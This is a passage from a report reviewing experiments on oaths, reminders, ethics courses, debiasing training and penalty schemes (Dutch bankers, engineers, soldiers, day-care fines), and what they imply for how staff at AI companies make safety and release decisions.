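*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) examined finished work, whereas McNamara and colleagues recorded what people said they would do. About 400 machine-learning engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's maths test scores from details on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the others were freelancers.

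The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received data with a realistic selection problem, meaning that the people in it were not representative of the people whose scores the algorithm would predict. The second received data without that problem. The third received the flawed data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder, and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for selection.

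The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. The difference is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the people in some group really score 250, and three engineers' algorithms predict 230, 240 and 250 for them. The average prediction is 10 too low, which is the bias. The predictions also differ from one another, which is the variance. The average squared error is the sum of the two:

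average squared error = bias² + variance

Here the errors are 20, 10 and 0, so the average squared error is (400 + 100 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 167, of which 100 comes from bias and 67 from variance. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful and they predict 238, 240 and 242, the average squared error falls by more than a third, to about 103, but the average prediction is still 10 too low.

If an AI company warned its evaluators not to underestimate a model, their estimates might likewise agree more closely but still share the same optimism. That could do harm, because a committee that sees three evaluators agree may take this as a sign that they are right.

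The technical paper explained how to address the problem, and the engineers who understood it did reduce bias. But most did not follow the advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The success of those who understood the paper is also weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment, because the researchers could randomize who received the paper but not who understood it. Engineers who understand a paper on selection may well be better at correcting for selection without one.

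Better data did the most to reduce bias. Cowgill and colleagues attribute a third of its benefit to effort, because engineers with good data worked longer and responded more to incentives. If evaluators behave the same way, a company might improve their judgment more by giving them tests they trust than by telling them to be careful.

The researchers also asked whether some engineers were less prone to bias than others. Women and members of minorities did not write less biased code, and neither did people who scored low on a psychological test of implicit bias. However, men's errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman cancelled out more error than averaging those of two men. This suggests choosing reviewers who make different mistakes from one another, even if they don't make fewer.

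The bootcamp engineers had a median of about eight months' work experience, and predicting maths scores is a much better defined task than deciding whether a model is safe. The researchers' workshop summary also gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how much difference a reminder makes.

### Reminding bankers of an oath

Since January 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works in the financial sector to swear and sign an oath at a ceremony. Among other things, they promise to "make the customer's interests central" and to act openly. A disciplinary body can punish them for breaking the oath, but it ruled in only 21 cases in 2019, when about 87,000 bank employees were under oath.

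In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) tested whether a reminder of the oath changes the advice that customers get. They sent 51 trained auditors to 201 branches of two large banks. Each auditor posed as an ordinary customer who was considering a loan for an €8,000 car and had €12,000 in savings with no particular plans for the money. A Dutch budgeting institute recommends keeping about €3,800 in reserve in this situation, which leaves €8,200, enough to buy the car without borrowing. The bank, however, earns more if the customer takes the loan. Dutch advisers may not receive commission, but selling loans can still help them meet targets and advance their careers.

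A third of the advisers heard only this story. With another third, the auditor first said she had heard of the banker's oath and asked what it was for. With the rest, she did not mention the oath, but complained that her own bank seemed to care more about profits than clients and asked how the adviser's bank protected its clients' interests. After each visit, the auditor rated from 0 to 6 how strongly the adviser had recommended the loan and how strongly he had recommended using savings. The lean towards the loan is the first rating minus the second, so it runs from −6 to +6.

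| | No reminder | Question about clients' interests | Question about the oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who favoured the loan | 46.3% | 35.8% | 29.9% |
| Advisers who favoured neither option | 4.5% | 11.9% | 17.9% |
| Average lean towards the loan | −0.36 | −0.51 | −0.55 |
| Average lean that policy experts predicted | +0.77 | −0.68 | −0.75 |

The question about the oath reduced the share of advisers who favoured the loan by 16.4 percentage points. The effect is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 33 points, because each group had only 67 advisers. The result contradicts the ACM experiment less than it seems to, because an analysis of the professionals' answers to a single vignette in that experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting a 16-point effect.

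Most of the change was a move to neutral advice. Advisers who heard about the oath pushed the loan less often but did not push savings much harder, so the average lean between the two hardly changed. For a customer who should not borrow, neutral advice is better than bad advice but falls short of the oath. A reminder at an AI company might likewise lead people to say "there are arguments on both sides" instead of "release it", which would help only if someone else at the meeting were ready to argue for a delay.

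Before the results were known, 122 experts from the Dutch central bank, the financial markets authority, several ministries and similar bodies predicted them for a reward. They expected the question about the oath to shift the average lean by 1.52 points, but the actual shift was 0.19. A sample of 502 working adults, standing in for customers, came closer with a prediction of 0.57. Weitzel and Kirchler speculate that regulators may want to believe both that banks behave badly when left alone and that regulation works. Anyone who designs an oath or a code for AI developers has a similar reason to overestimate its effect.

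Weitzel and Kirchler conclude that the oath does more than draw attention to clients' interests, because asking advisers about those interests had no significant effect. The evidence for this is thin, since 24 of 67 advisers favoured the loan after the question about clients' interests and 20 of 67 did after the question about the oath, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear why the question about the oath worked. Weitzel and Kirchler asked 130 financial professionals for their explanations. A quarter thought the question created a sense of moral obligation, and 22% thought it reminded advisers to act in the customer's interest. But 30% thought it suggested the customer might file a complaint, and 20% thought it suggested the customer understood finance. If half the effect comes from who is asking, a company could not reproduce it by printing its code at the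 top of a form. It would need somebody at the meeting who could object and be heard, such as an outside reviewer.

Above all, the experiment tested the reminder, not the oath. Every adviser had already sworn to put customers first, and nearly half of those who got no reminder still favoured the loan. There was no comparison group of advisers who had never sworn, so the experiment can't show whether the oath lowered that share.

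### Reminding bankers of their job

One argument for an oath is that it makes people think of themselves as professionals, but whether that helps depends on what they associate with their profession. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, recruited 128 employees of a large international bank for an online survey. Some answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them, and the others answered seven about unrelated matters, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, with about $20 at stake on each toss. They collected the money only if they reported at least as many wins as a randomly drawn person from an earlier trial.

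Nobody could tell whether any one person lied, but an honest group should report wins about half the time. The employees who had answered the unrelated questions reported 51.6%. Those who had answered questions about their work reported 58.2%, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033). If people lie only about tosses they lost, the 8.2 extra wins per 100 tosses mean that this group misreported about 16% of its 50 expected losses. Questions about work had no significant effect on 133 employees in other industries, and questions about banking had none on 222 students. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the culture of banking weakens the norm of honesty. They recommended changing that culture through measures including a professional oath supported by ethics training, but the University of Zurich (2014) acknowledged in a summary that the effect of such an oath "remains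 to be tested".

Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argued instead that the bankers may have been meeting their industry's professional requirements, and that the experiment cannot distinguish this from a bad culture. The employees in other industries also reported wins 57.8% of the time overall, so thinking about work seems to have made the bankers about as dishonest as other employees already were.

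In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with 768 bankers and 514 non-bankers. The non-bankers in the Middle East and Europe worked for financial regulators. The table gives the average number of wins people reported in ten tosses.

| Sample | Not asked about their job | Asked about their job |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers in the original study | 5.16 | 5.82 |
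| Bankers, Asia-Pacific | 5.30 | 5.40 |
| Bankers, Middle East | 5.49 | 5.69 |
| Non-bankers, Asia-Pacific | 5.48 | 5.85 |
| Financial regulators, Middle East | 5.11 | 5.03 |
| Financial regulators, Europe | 5.26 | 5.22 |

None of the differences in the new samples is statistically significant. In the two new groups of bankers combined, questions about work added 0.12 wins (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.36). That interval excludes an effect as large as the original 0.66. But the original estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from about 0 to 1.3, and chance could explain the gap between the two studies. A small effect in both studies fits the data about as well as a large effect in one bank and none elsewhere.

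Some differences between the studies make them harder to compare. The bankers in the new study worked in commercial rather than investment banking, and each toss was worth about $14. In the Middle East, the questions may not have made people think about banking. Both studies checked this by asking people to complete word fragments, on the theory that someone thinking about banking will turn "_ _ o c k" into "stock". In the Middle Eastern group that had answered questions about work, 47 of 71 people wrote "clock" and two wrote "stock". Rahwan and colleagues think the word test may have failed rather than the questions, since commercial bankers deal less in stocks and local English differs.

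The most serious problem with the replication is that banks chose whether to take part. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks accepted. Banks that were confident of their culture had more reason to accept, particularly after the publicity around the original study. The replication is therefore good evidence that thinking about work does not make bankers dishonest everywhere, but its results may not apply to the banks that refused.

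### What an AI company could use

The experiments separately tested the effects of having a code of ethics, reminding people of it when they make decisions, and staff seeing themselves as members of a profession. An AI company could easily have one of these without the others.

Simply having a code looks like the weakest of these measures. Some AI developers say in interviews that they never consult one, and an unread code cannot influence them more than the ACM's code influenced developers who had just been shown it. Even for the Dutch advisers, who had sworn an oath, it seems to have mattered whether someone reminded them of it.

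A reminder at the moment of decision has better support, but most of it comes from one experiment whose true effect could be close to zero. Reminders probably suit some safety decisions more than others. The advisers talked to each customer for about ten minutes and may not have been thinking about their oath. People who have spent three weeks on a risk report have not forgotten that safety matters, so a reminder at the final meeting is likely to help them less. It may help more when an evaluator is deciding late on a Friday whether to try another way of drawing out a model's abilities, because that choice is quick, made alone, and easy to get wrong through inattention.

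A professional identity could make AI developers behave better or worse. When asked about their work, frontier developers might think of a duty to the public or of a competitor about to launch. People who propose an oath for AI engineers assume that it would strengthen the sense of duty, but the Dutch experiment cannot confirm this because all of its advisers had sworn an oath. The coin-tossing task would be a simple way to learn what the job currently brings to mind. However, it measures petty dishonesty, which may have little to do with how someone judges a safeguard, and the companies most worth testing would probably decline, as most of the banks did.

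A company could test reminders on its own staff by putting a short statement of the evaluator's duty at the top of a random half of its test-planning forms. A second team would then record how often testing stopped too early in each group. If the true effect were as large as the one in the Dutch banks, a drop from 46% to 30%, the company would need about 134 plans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. No developer makes 268 major release decisions in a few years, but evaluators may well make that many smaller decisions about how hard to test.

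## Studies of ethics courses and decision training

An ethics course lasts hours or years, so it can attempt more than a reminder, which takes a few seconds and at best brings back something a person already believes. A course may improve people's knowledge of the rules, their moral reasoning (how well they think through a dilemma), their stated intention to act well, or their behaviour. One can improve without the others. For example, an evaluator at an AI company might know which test results must go to the safety committee, reason well about who would bear the risk, and promise on a questionnaire to report a bad result, but still leave it out of the summary the night before a launch. Most studies of ethics courses measure one of the first three outcomes, because a questionnaire costs much less than observing people at work.

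### Courses in research and business ethics

Many universities teach young scientists the responsible conduct of research, which covers topics such as faked data, authorship and the treatment of people in experiments. Antes, Murphy and colleagues (2009) pooled 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* and found a modest overall benefit of about 0.4 standard deviations. With a benefit of that size, the average student who had taken a course would score higher than about 66% of those who had not, compared with 50% if the course had no effect.

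Logan Watts and colleagues published another meta-analysis, *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (2017), covering 66 studies and about 10,000 participants. The average benefit was about 0.5 standard deviations, and newer courses did better than older ones.

Results for business ethics look worse on average. Waples, Antes and colleagues (2009), in *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction*, pooled 25 programmes and found a minimal impact on perceptions, awareness and behaviour. A newer meta-analysis by Medeiros and colleagues, *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017), found better results for focused workshops for professionals. According to Gulseren and Turner's *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions* (2019), it found that working professionals gained a lot, while undergraduates and MBA students gained little, and that courses of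 four to nine hours did better than shorter or longer ones. It also found a large effect only on ethical decision-making, with small effects on attitudes.

If those results carry over to AI companies, they are good news, because the staff there are professionals with little time. But people often choose to attend professional workshops, and someone who chooses to spend a day on ethics may be more willing to learn than a student who needs the credit.

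The same caution applies to most of what researchers know about course design. Antes and colleagues found that the more successful courses were separate seminars rather than sessions inside existing courses, and that they used cases, student participation and practice in making realistic decisions. But nobody assigned these features to courses at random. A university that pays for a separate seminar may also hire a better teacher, and the teacher's effect would then look like an effect of the seminar format. With only 26 evaluations in the meta-analysis and many features to compare, some features will also be associated with good results by chance.

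A later meta-analysis of 75 effect sizes from 30 studies, *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, avoided one of these problems by analysing each learning outcome separately. Students gained more knowledge when they worked individually and when they discussed and applied ethical standards. For the other outcomes, successful courses tended to leave the standards out. Courses worked best when students became emotionally involved in working out how to deal with a problem. Calm intellectual discussion, often treated as the model for ethics teaching, did significantly worse. So a company that teaches its safety framework clause by clause may produce staff who know the framework well but handle hard cases no better than before.

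### How much the tests can show

How much a benefit of half a standard deviation means depends on the test used to measure it. The Defining Issues Test, a popular choice, presents dilemmas such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and asks people to rank the considerations that matter most. People score higher for choosing principles over self-interest or a wish to please, but someone can score well by recognising which answers sound principled. James Rest, the psychologist who devised the test, treated moral judgment as one of four things a person needs to act well. The other three are noticing that a situation raises a moral question, wanting to do the right thing, and having the character to see it through. Gulseren and Turner note that courses can teach noticing and judging more easily than the other two. Pressure to launch a product mostly weakens the desire to do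 the right thing and the ability to see it through.

The evaluations have other weaknesses. Many compare the same students before and after a course, so an improvement may come from taking the test twice. A teacher who both gives the course and writes the test can unintentionally teach the answers. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online* adds that many published evaluations omit essential information about their methods, and Medeiros and colleagues found considerable problems with many of the measures in business ethics. Still, the weaker study designs do not seem to have produced the gains by themselves. According to Gulseren and Turner, when Waples and colleagues compared designs, the studies with a before-and-after test and a comparison group showed the largest effects.

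Benefits also vary considerably between programmes, according to Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues in *How Do We Know What Works?*, so a company cannot expect the average benefit from whatever course it buys. In medicine, by contrast, *Bioethical knowledge in students and health professionals*, a review that included 16 studies of training, found most courses effective and all the formats for working professionals equally effective. That result is slightly suspicious, because if an intensive workshop and a programme spread over months do equally well, the test may be measuring only whether people attended a course.

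These meta-analyses also don't count as independent confirmations of one another, because the psychologist Michael Mumford is an author of most of them, including the ones led by Antes, Waples, Watts and Medeiros. A US National Academies committee commissioned him to review the field in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Training* (2017) and concluded that the evidence base still needed strengthening.

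Some training may backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* (2019) reports an experiment in which 201 working scientists spent a few minutes on a writing task, which for a random half was meant to make them want to act consistently with their own ethical values. All of them then judged 15 dubious practices, such as dropping inconvenient data. The values task did not make scientists less willing to use these practices, and it showed some tendency to make them rationalise. The paper also cites earlier work in which research-ethics training left people overconfident about handling ethical problems. This risk matters for AI companies because an executive who has just passed a course on responsible release may feel less need to listen to an objection.

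### Ethics inside a technical degree

Universities increasingly teach ethics to programmers within technical courses. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme sends philosophers into computer science classes to teach a session on an ethical question that the course material raises. A machine learning class, for instance, might discuss what makes a classifier discriminatory. The sessions are meant to help students treat ethical questions as part of building software. This approach conflicts with a meta-analysis by Antes and colleagues, which found that separate seminars do better, although it covered very different courses.

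Nobody yet knows whether the sessions change what graduates build. Barbara Grosz and colleagues reported in *Embedded EthiCS* (2019) that most students surveyed found the sessions interesting. In *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (2022), Diane Horton and colleagues reported on surveys of students in a similar programme at the University of Toronto, which found gains in their interest in ethics and in their confidence about dealing with ethical questions. The gain in interest is worth having, but the gain in confidence is harder to interpret, because other training has produced overconfidence and a survey cannot show whether students' ability also grew.

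Students are also influenced by the rest of their degree, not just by a single session. For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed more than 300 engineering students at four American colleges from their first year until after graduation. She periodically asked how important they found their professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social consciousness. Their concern for public welfare fell significantly during their education. Students who said their programmes put more emphasis on ethical and social issues tended to care more about them.

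Cech blamed an engineering culture that treats technical problems as real work and social questions as a distraction. She followed only engineers, so her study can't rule out that other students, such as those in history, also became less idealistic between 18 and 23. Students who care about public welfare may also notice ethics in their courses more than others do, which would produce the link between emphasis and concern even if the courses changed nobody. Still, engineering codes of ethics require engineers to put public welfare first, yet the degree that prepares them for this seems, at best, not to have stopped their interest in it from falling. The effect of a lecture on AI risk during an engineer's first week at a company might fade in the same way if every later conversation is about benchmarks and launch dates.

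### Studies that measured behaviour

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had published several of the studies in which ethics professors behaved no better than other people. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), he, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether an ordinary philosophy class changes what students do. They assigned 1,332 students in four large classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a comparison, the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes in discussion with a teaching assistant. They then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from before and after the class for 495 of the students.

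Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards the figure fell to 45% in the group that had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% in the other. On a later questionnaire, 43% of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. So the class changed opinion by about 14 percentage points and purchases by about 7.

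This evidence is unusually good because it has a comparison group and doesn't depend on students' own reports. However, few students used the food vouchers that the researchers gave them as a second way to measure their choices, and this measure showed no effect. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the article, the video or the discussion made the difference. In a similar experiment at another college, Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave students a talk about the effects of meat on health and the climate. Their paper, *Eating to save the planet* (2020), reports that the chance of buying a meal with meat fell by 4.6 percentage points and that the change in diet was still detectable at the end of the academic year.

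A student choosing lunch needs nobody's permission and loses almost nothing by choosing the vegetables. An evaluator at an AI company deciding whether to run one more test is in a fairly similar position, but someone arguing against a release in front of the chief executive is not. The lunch experiment provides little evidence about whether a class would give that person the courage to object. The class also taught a specific conclusion about a specific act, while a general course on AI ethics would not usually tell an evaluator what to do in a particular case.

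In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011), Christopher Warner and colleagues studied ethics training under pressure, in an American infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. Halfway through a 15-month deployment with heavy fighting, the soldiers' own leaders showed them film clips and led discussions about how to treat civilians. The researchers had an anonymous survey of 397 soldiers from before the training and surveyed 421 others, chosen at random, three months after it.

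Before the training, 13.6% of the soldiers said they had needlessly damaged or destroyed private property, compared with 5.0% afterwards. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. Both changes are much too large to be due to chance. But the whole brigade took the training, so the study had no control group. Violence in Iraq was also falling during those months, and Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct better than anything else they measured. Soldiers who saw less fighting would probably have damaged less property even without the training.

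The soldiers were reporting on themselves, so some of the drop may also reflect a clearer idea of what not to admit, even anonymously. Less fighting is a harder way to explain the jump in willingness to report comrades, though that is a stated intention and many of the soldiers would never have to act on it. If the training did cause the jump, it may be because the soldiers' own leaders gave it. When a sergeant tells his men that he expects them to report abuse, he changes their guess about what will happen to them if they do, which an outside lecturer cannot do. An AI company that wanted the same effect would need its executives to lead the discussion and mean what they say.

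### Training in judgment itself

Staff who care a great deal about safety can still make many bad safety decisions because they misread the evidence, and an ethics course would not obviously help them. Two lines of research test training meant to reduce these errors.

Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. Carey Morewedge and colleagues developed a computer game in which players investigate a mystery, then see where they fell for this and other biases and practise avoiding them. In laboratory tests, a single session reduced the biases, and much of the effect remained two months later. Critics of such training usually object that people in a laboratory know they are being tested for bias. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge avoided this problem in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They gave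 the training to 290 graduate students in three professional programmes, who also had to solve a business case for a course. Because of the timetable, some students solved the case before the training and others after it. Nobody told them that the two were connected.

In the case, which was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, a racing team must decide whether to enter a race although its engine has sometimes failed. The evidence seems to support racing until the reader asks which data are missing. Students who had already had the training were less likely to choose to race.

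Racing was the wrong answer, so training that only made people nervous would have produced the same result. The researchers examined the students' written reasoning and found less one-sided testing of the favoured option among those who had trained, which is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out. A second case in which the bold choice was correct would have settled the question. The training timetable was also not random. In addition, the case gave students all the relevant information in a few pages, while an AI evaluator first has to decide which information to collect.

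Even so, this is one of the most relevant results for AI developers, because the training targets the habit that leads evaluators to trust a low score from a half-hearted test. The training takes an afternoon at most, and it changed a decision people made without any reminder of what they had been taught.

The other line of research trained people to estimate probabilities. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored tournaments in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock analysed the tournaments in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a training module of less than an hour, which taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events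 had happened, to average several estimates, and to review their own mistakes. Over four years, the trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than the untrained ones.

The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. If a forecaster gives 60% to an event that then happens, the score is (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. A 62% forecast would have scored about 0.144, or 10% better. The training therefore helped roughly as much as moving every forecast from 60% two points in the right direction. One such shift would rarely change a decision, but the training takes only an hour, and the gain appeared in each of the four years with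 new questions.

These results are more encouraging about political forecasting than the older study of experts, which left Kahneman and Klein pessimistic. Most tournament questions had an answer within months, and forecasters received a score for each, feedback that the older experts mostly lacked. Practice also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training. AI developers face many questions that can be answered as quickly, such as whether outside testers will break a safeguard within 30 days or how much a second team will raise a score. Training should help with these, but it may not help with estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because forecasters would get no such feedback.

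### Programmes for AI developers

*Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctoral programme in health data science at the University of Oxford that builds ethics into all four years. Students take lecture courses on data protection law, the ethics of data science, and responsible research. They must then apply what they learn by presenting an ethical assessment with each first-year project and later with their thesis plans. In class, they take the role of the researchers in cases adapted from real projects and analyse the ethical problem without having to agree on a solution.

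This training has several features associated with larger effects in the meta-analyses, especially realistic cases and repeated practice. The evidence that it works consists of reflections by two second-year students, who are also the paper's lead authors. One of them observes that researchers used to improving a measurable score must adjust to problems that don't have one. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that "we will have to wait and see" whether the training produces responsible researchers.

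Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe (2025), in *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*, tried a much shorter exercise with working professionals. Seven employees of a Dutch bank, four of them data scientists, spent about two and a half hours with a professional facilitator. The bank uses AI to look for fraud and terrorist financing, and the session's question was "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?" Each participant described a real experience that had left them unsure what to do, and the group chose one to examine.

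The chosen story came from a legal specialist who had taken a call from a bank customer with an Arabic surname. The bank's system had frozen her account after she gave money to an Islamic foundation. Procedure required the employee to tell her that the freeze was related to terrorism and to transfer the call at once. Her explanation sounded plausible, and the employee asked a manager, who did not change the instruction. It later turned out that the customer had done nothing wrong. The participants first had to establish what had happened, and the facilitator cut them short when they began to judge. Then each said what they would have felt, thought and done in the employee's place. One data scientist would have supported the investigation and felt fairly comfortable about it. Another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to find out how often it was wrong.

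Wilders and colleagues conclude that the dialogue cultivated practical wisdom and strengthened fortitude, the courage to voice concerns under pressure, but their evidence cannot support this. They took no measurements before or after the session, had no comparison group, and worked from a note-taker's minutes. The participants did not talk in terms of virtues, and the researchers matched the virtues to their remarks afterwards. The minutes do show that seven colleagues disagreed openly about empathy and automation for an afternoon, which may be rare in a bank.

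The story also shows a problem that better training would not solve. The employee judged the situation correctly, felt uneasy, and raised it with a manager. Nothing in the account suggests that the employee lacked practical wisdom, but the procedure left no discretion to use it. Wilders and colleagues acknowledge that dialogue cannot remove such barriers, and they suggest leaving senior managers out of early sessions so that others speak freely. At an AI company, that would exclude the people who make the final decision on a release.

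Other programmes are less closely related to safety decisions or have even less evidence behind them. Higher Ed Dive, an education news site, describes a University of Florida course in which students play members of a technology company, including the program manager, the budget holder and the ethicist, and discuss the risks of releasing a product without enough testing. It reports no evaluation of the course. According to NPR's *The philosopher trying to teach ethics to AI developers* (2026), Meghan Sullivan of the University of Notre Dame has been meeting developers in Silicon Valley, where most are curious and a few find it "cute" that she thinks virtue still matters. She also attended a two-day summit at Anthropic in March 2026, but it was about how the company's model Claude should treat users, such as people who are grieving, rather than how its staff should make decisions. *Behavior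 Matters* (Dong, Patil and colleagues, 2024) proposes research that would borrow methods used to help people stop smoking, for example by having software prompt data scientists to check a model's consequences as they work. This resembles the reminders in the earlier experiments more than a course.

Tabletop exercises, in which people act out their roles in an imagined crisis, might suit rare decisions better than lectures do. In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024), Anthropic promised to run exercises to prepare for incidents such as having to pause training when a model reaches a capability threshold, but it did not promise to publish the results. Outside the companies, the role-playing game Intelligence Rising puts players in charge of governments and AI companies in a technological race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross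 Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes patterns that facilitators saw across 43 games. These patterns are useful for thinking about races, but the study did not test whether players made better decisions afterwards.

None of these programmes for AI developers comes with a controlled test of whether it improves decisions. The companies may run other, private training and may have measured its effects. Unless they publish the results, outsiders have to rely on the studies of soldiers, scientists and students.

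A company could do better fairly cheaply by copying the design of the debiasing study. It could collect old evaluation files in which a later team found that the first had underestimated a model, mix in files where the first team had been right, and remove the outcomes. It would then randomly assign staff to judge the files either before or after their training. With both kinds of file included, training that made people call every model dangerous would fail the test. If each person judged only one file and the training had the average effect of an ethics course in the sciences, about 0.4 standard deviations, the company would need roughly 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Few safety teams are that large, so each person would have to judge a dozen files or several companies would have to share their files.

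## Experiments and hospital studies on checklists and compliance rules

Training changes the person making a decision, while rules change the situation and may displace that person's judgment, as Power and O'Neill warned. To test this, researchers add a penalty or a minimum requirement to a choice people had been making freely and see whether they behave worse. Medical researchers have also counted deaths and complications before and after hospitals introduced checklists. These hospital studies cover real professionals doing dangerous work, but rarely show what they were thinking.

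### Penalties that change the question

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, ran three studies of dilemmas in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but each person saves money by leaving cooperation to the others. Participants played managers in a polluting industry whose firms had agreed to run expensive equipment to clean their emissions. Some faced no penalty for breaking the agreement, and others faced a weak one. In the first two studies, participants with the weak penalty cooperated less than those with none.

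The second study suggested that the penalty reduced cooperation by prompting people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. Suppose, for example, that the equipment costs 100 units to run, the fine for switching it off is 200, and inspectors catch one cheat in ten. The expected fine is 0.10 × 200 = 20, so switching the equipment off saves 80 on average, but a manager who thinks of the agreement as a promise would not make that calculation. At the same detection rate, a fine above 1,000 would make cheating unprofitable, so the finding counts against weak penalties rather than all penalties.

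In later experiments, Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2022), in *It's Just Business*, showed that whether people see a decision as a business or an ethical one affects how much they misrepresent the facts. The researchers could strengthen or weaken this effect by changing how people thought, for example how much they weighed costs against benefits or considered others. Tenbrunsel worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent evidence.

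AI developers are in a similar position to the polluters. A safety framework is a promise that costs money to keep, and a competitor may not be keeping a similar one. California's SB 53 sets civil penalties of at most $1 million per violation for breaking the framework, which is very little compared with the revenue from a frontier model. A company that had regarded its framework as a promise could start to regard breaking it as a modest expense. Nobody has tested whether this has happened. A company that publicly breaks the law also damages its reputation, a risk that people playing factory managers in an experiment do not face.

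Gneezy and Rustichini (2000, *A Fine is a Price*) found that a penalty could backfire outside the laboratory too. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon but the contract did not specify what would happen if they were late. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, and then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for a delay of ten minutes or more. Twelve weeks later, these centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the figures for each centre.

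| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine ended (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The usual explanation is that the fine led parents to stop seeing punctuality as a duty and treat the extra care as a service they could buy. The price was also reasonable. A babysitter in Haifa earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the 10-shekel fine would have bought 30 to 40 minutes of care, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

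Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which nobody's sense of duty changes. Before the fine, parents did not know what the centre would do if they were late too often. It might have asked them to take their child elsewhere. Parents took the fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen, so they gradually tested how late they could be. Removing the fine did not restore that uncertainty, which would explain why lateness stayed high.

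These explanations have different implications for compliance rules. If putting a price on lateness destroys the sense of duty, a company should avoid small penalties. If parents simply learned that the consequences were mild, a small penalty can work as long as a serious one remains possible. Staff at an AI company would likewise learn that the consequences were mild if a late evaluation led only to a line in a policy changelog.

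A French town later got the opposite result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Late pick-ups fell by almost 40%, from about 159 a month to 96. The town had first consulted parents and explained that lateness was hard on the staff, rather than that it cost money. The fine rose with the parents' income and the length of the delay, and the town could exclude a child in the worst cases. The drop is consistent with both explanations of the Haifa result, because the town respected parents' sense of duty and could also impose a severe penalty.

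The French study, in Asnières, had no comparison group, and parents there were already late for only about 0.6% of pick-ups. In Haifa the starting rate was nearer 5%, since each centre had about 34 children and 8 late arrivals in a five-day week. The fine in Asnières therefore affected a small minority of parents who were breaking a norm that almost everyone else kept.

Attempts to repeat the Haifa experiment have had mixed results. Gneezy and Rustichini repeated it in ten centres for *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), and lateness rose again. This time they had records for each family, which showed that the families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues used a vignette study with online participants and initially found the reverse. People expected to be late less often if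 there was a fine, and showed no sign of the shift in moral concern that the usual explanation predicts. However, these participants only imagined a fine and did not have three weeks to learn that lateness had no other consequences.

### The cost of a minimum requirement

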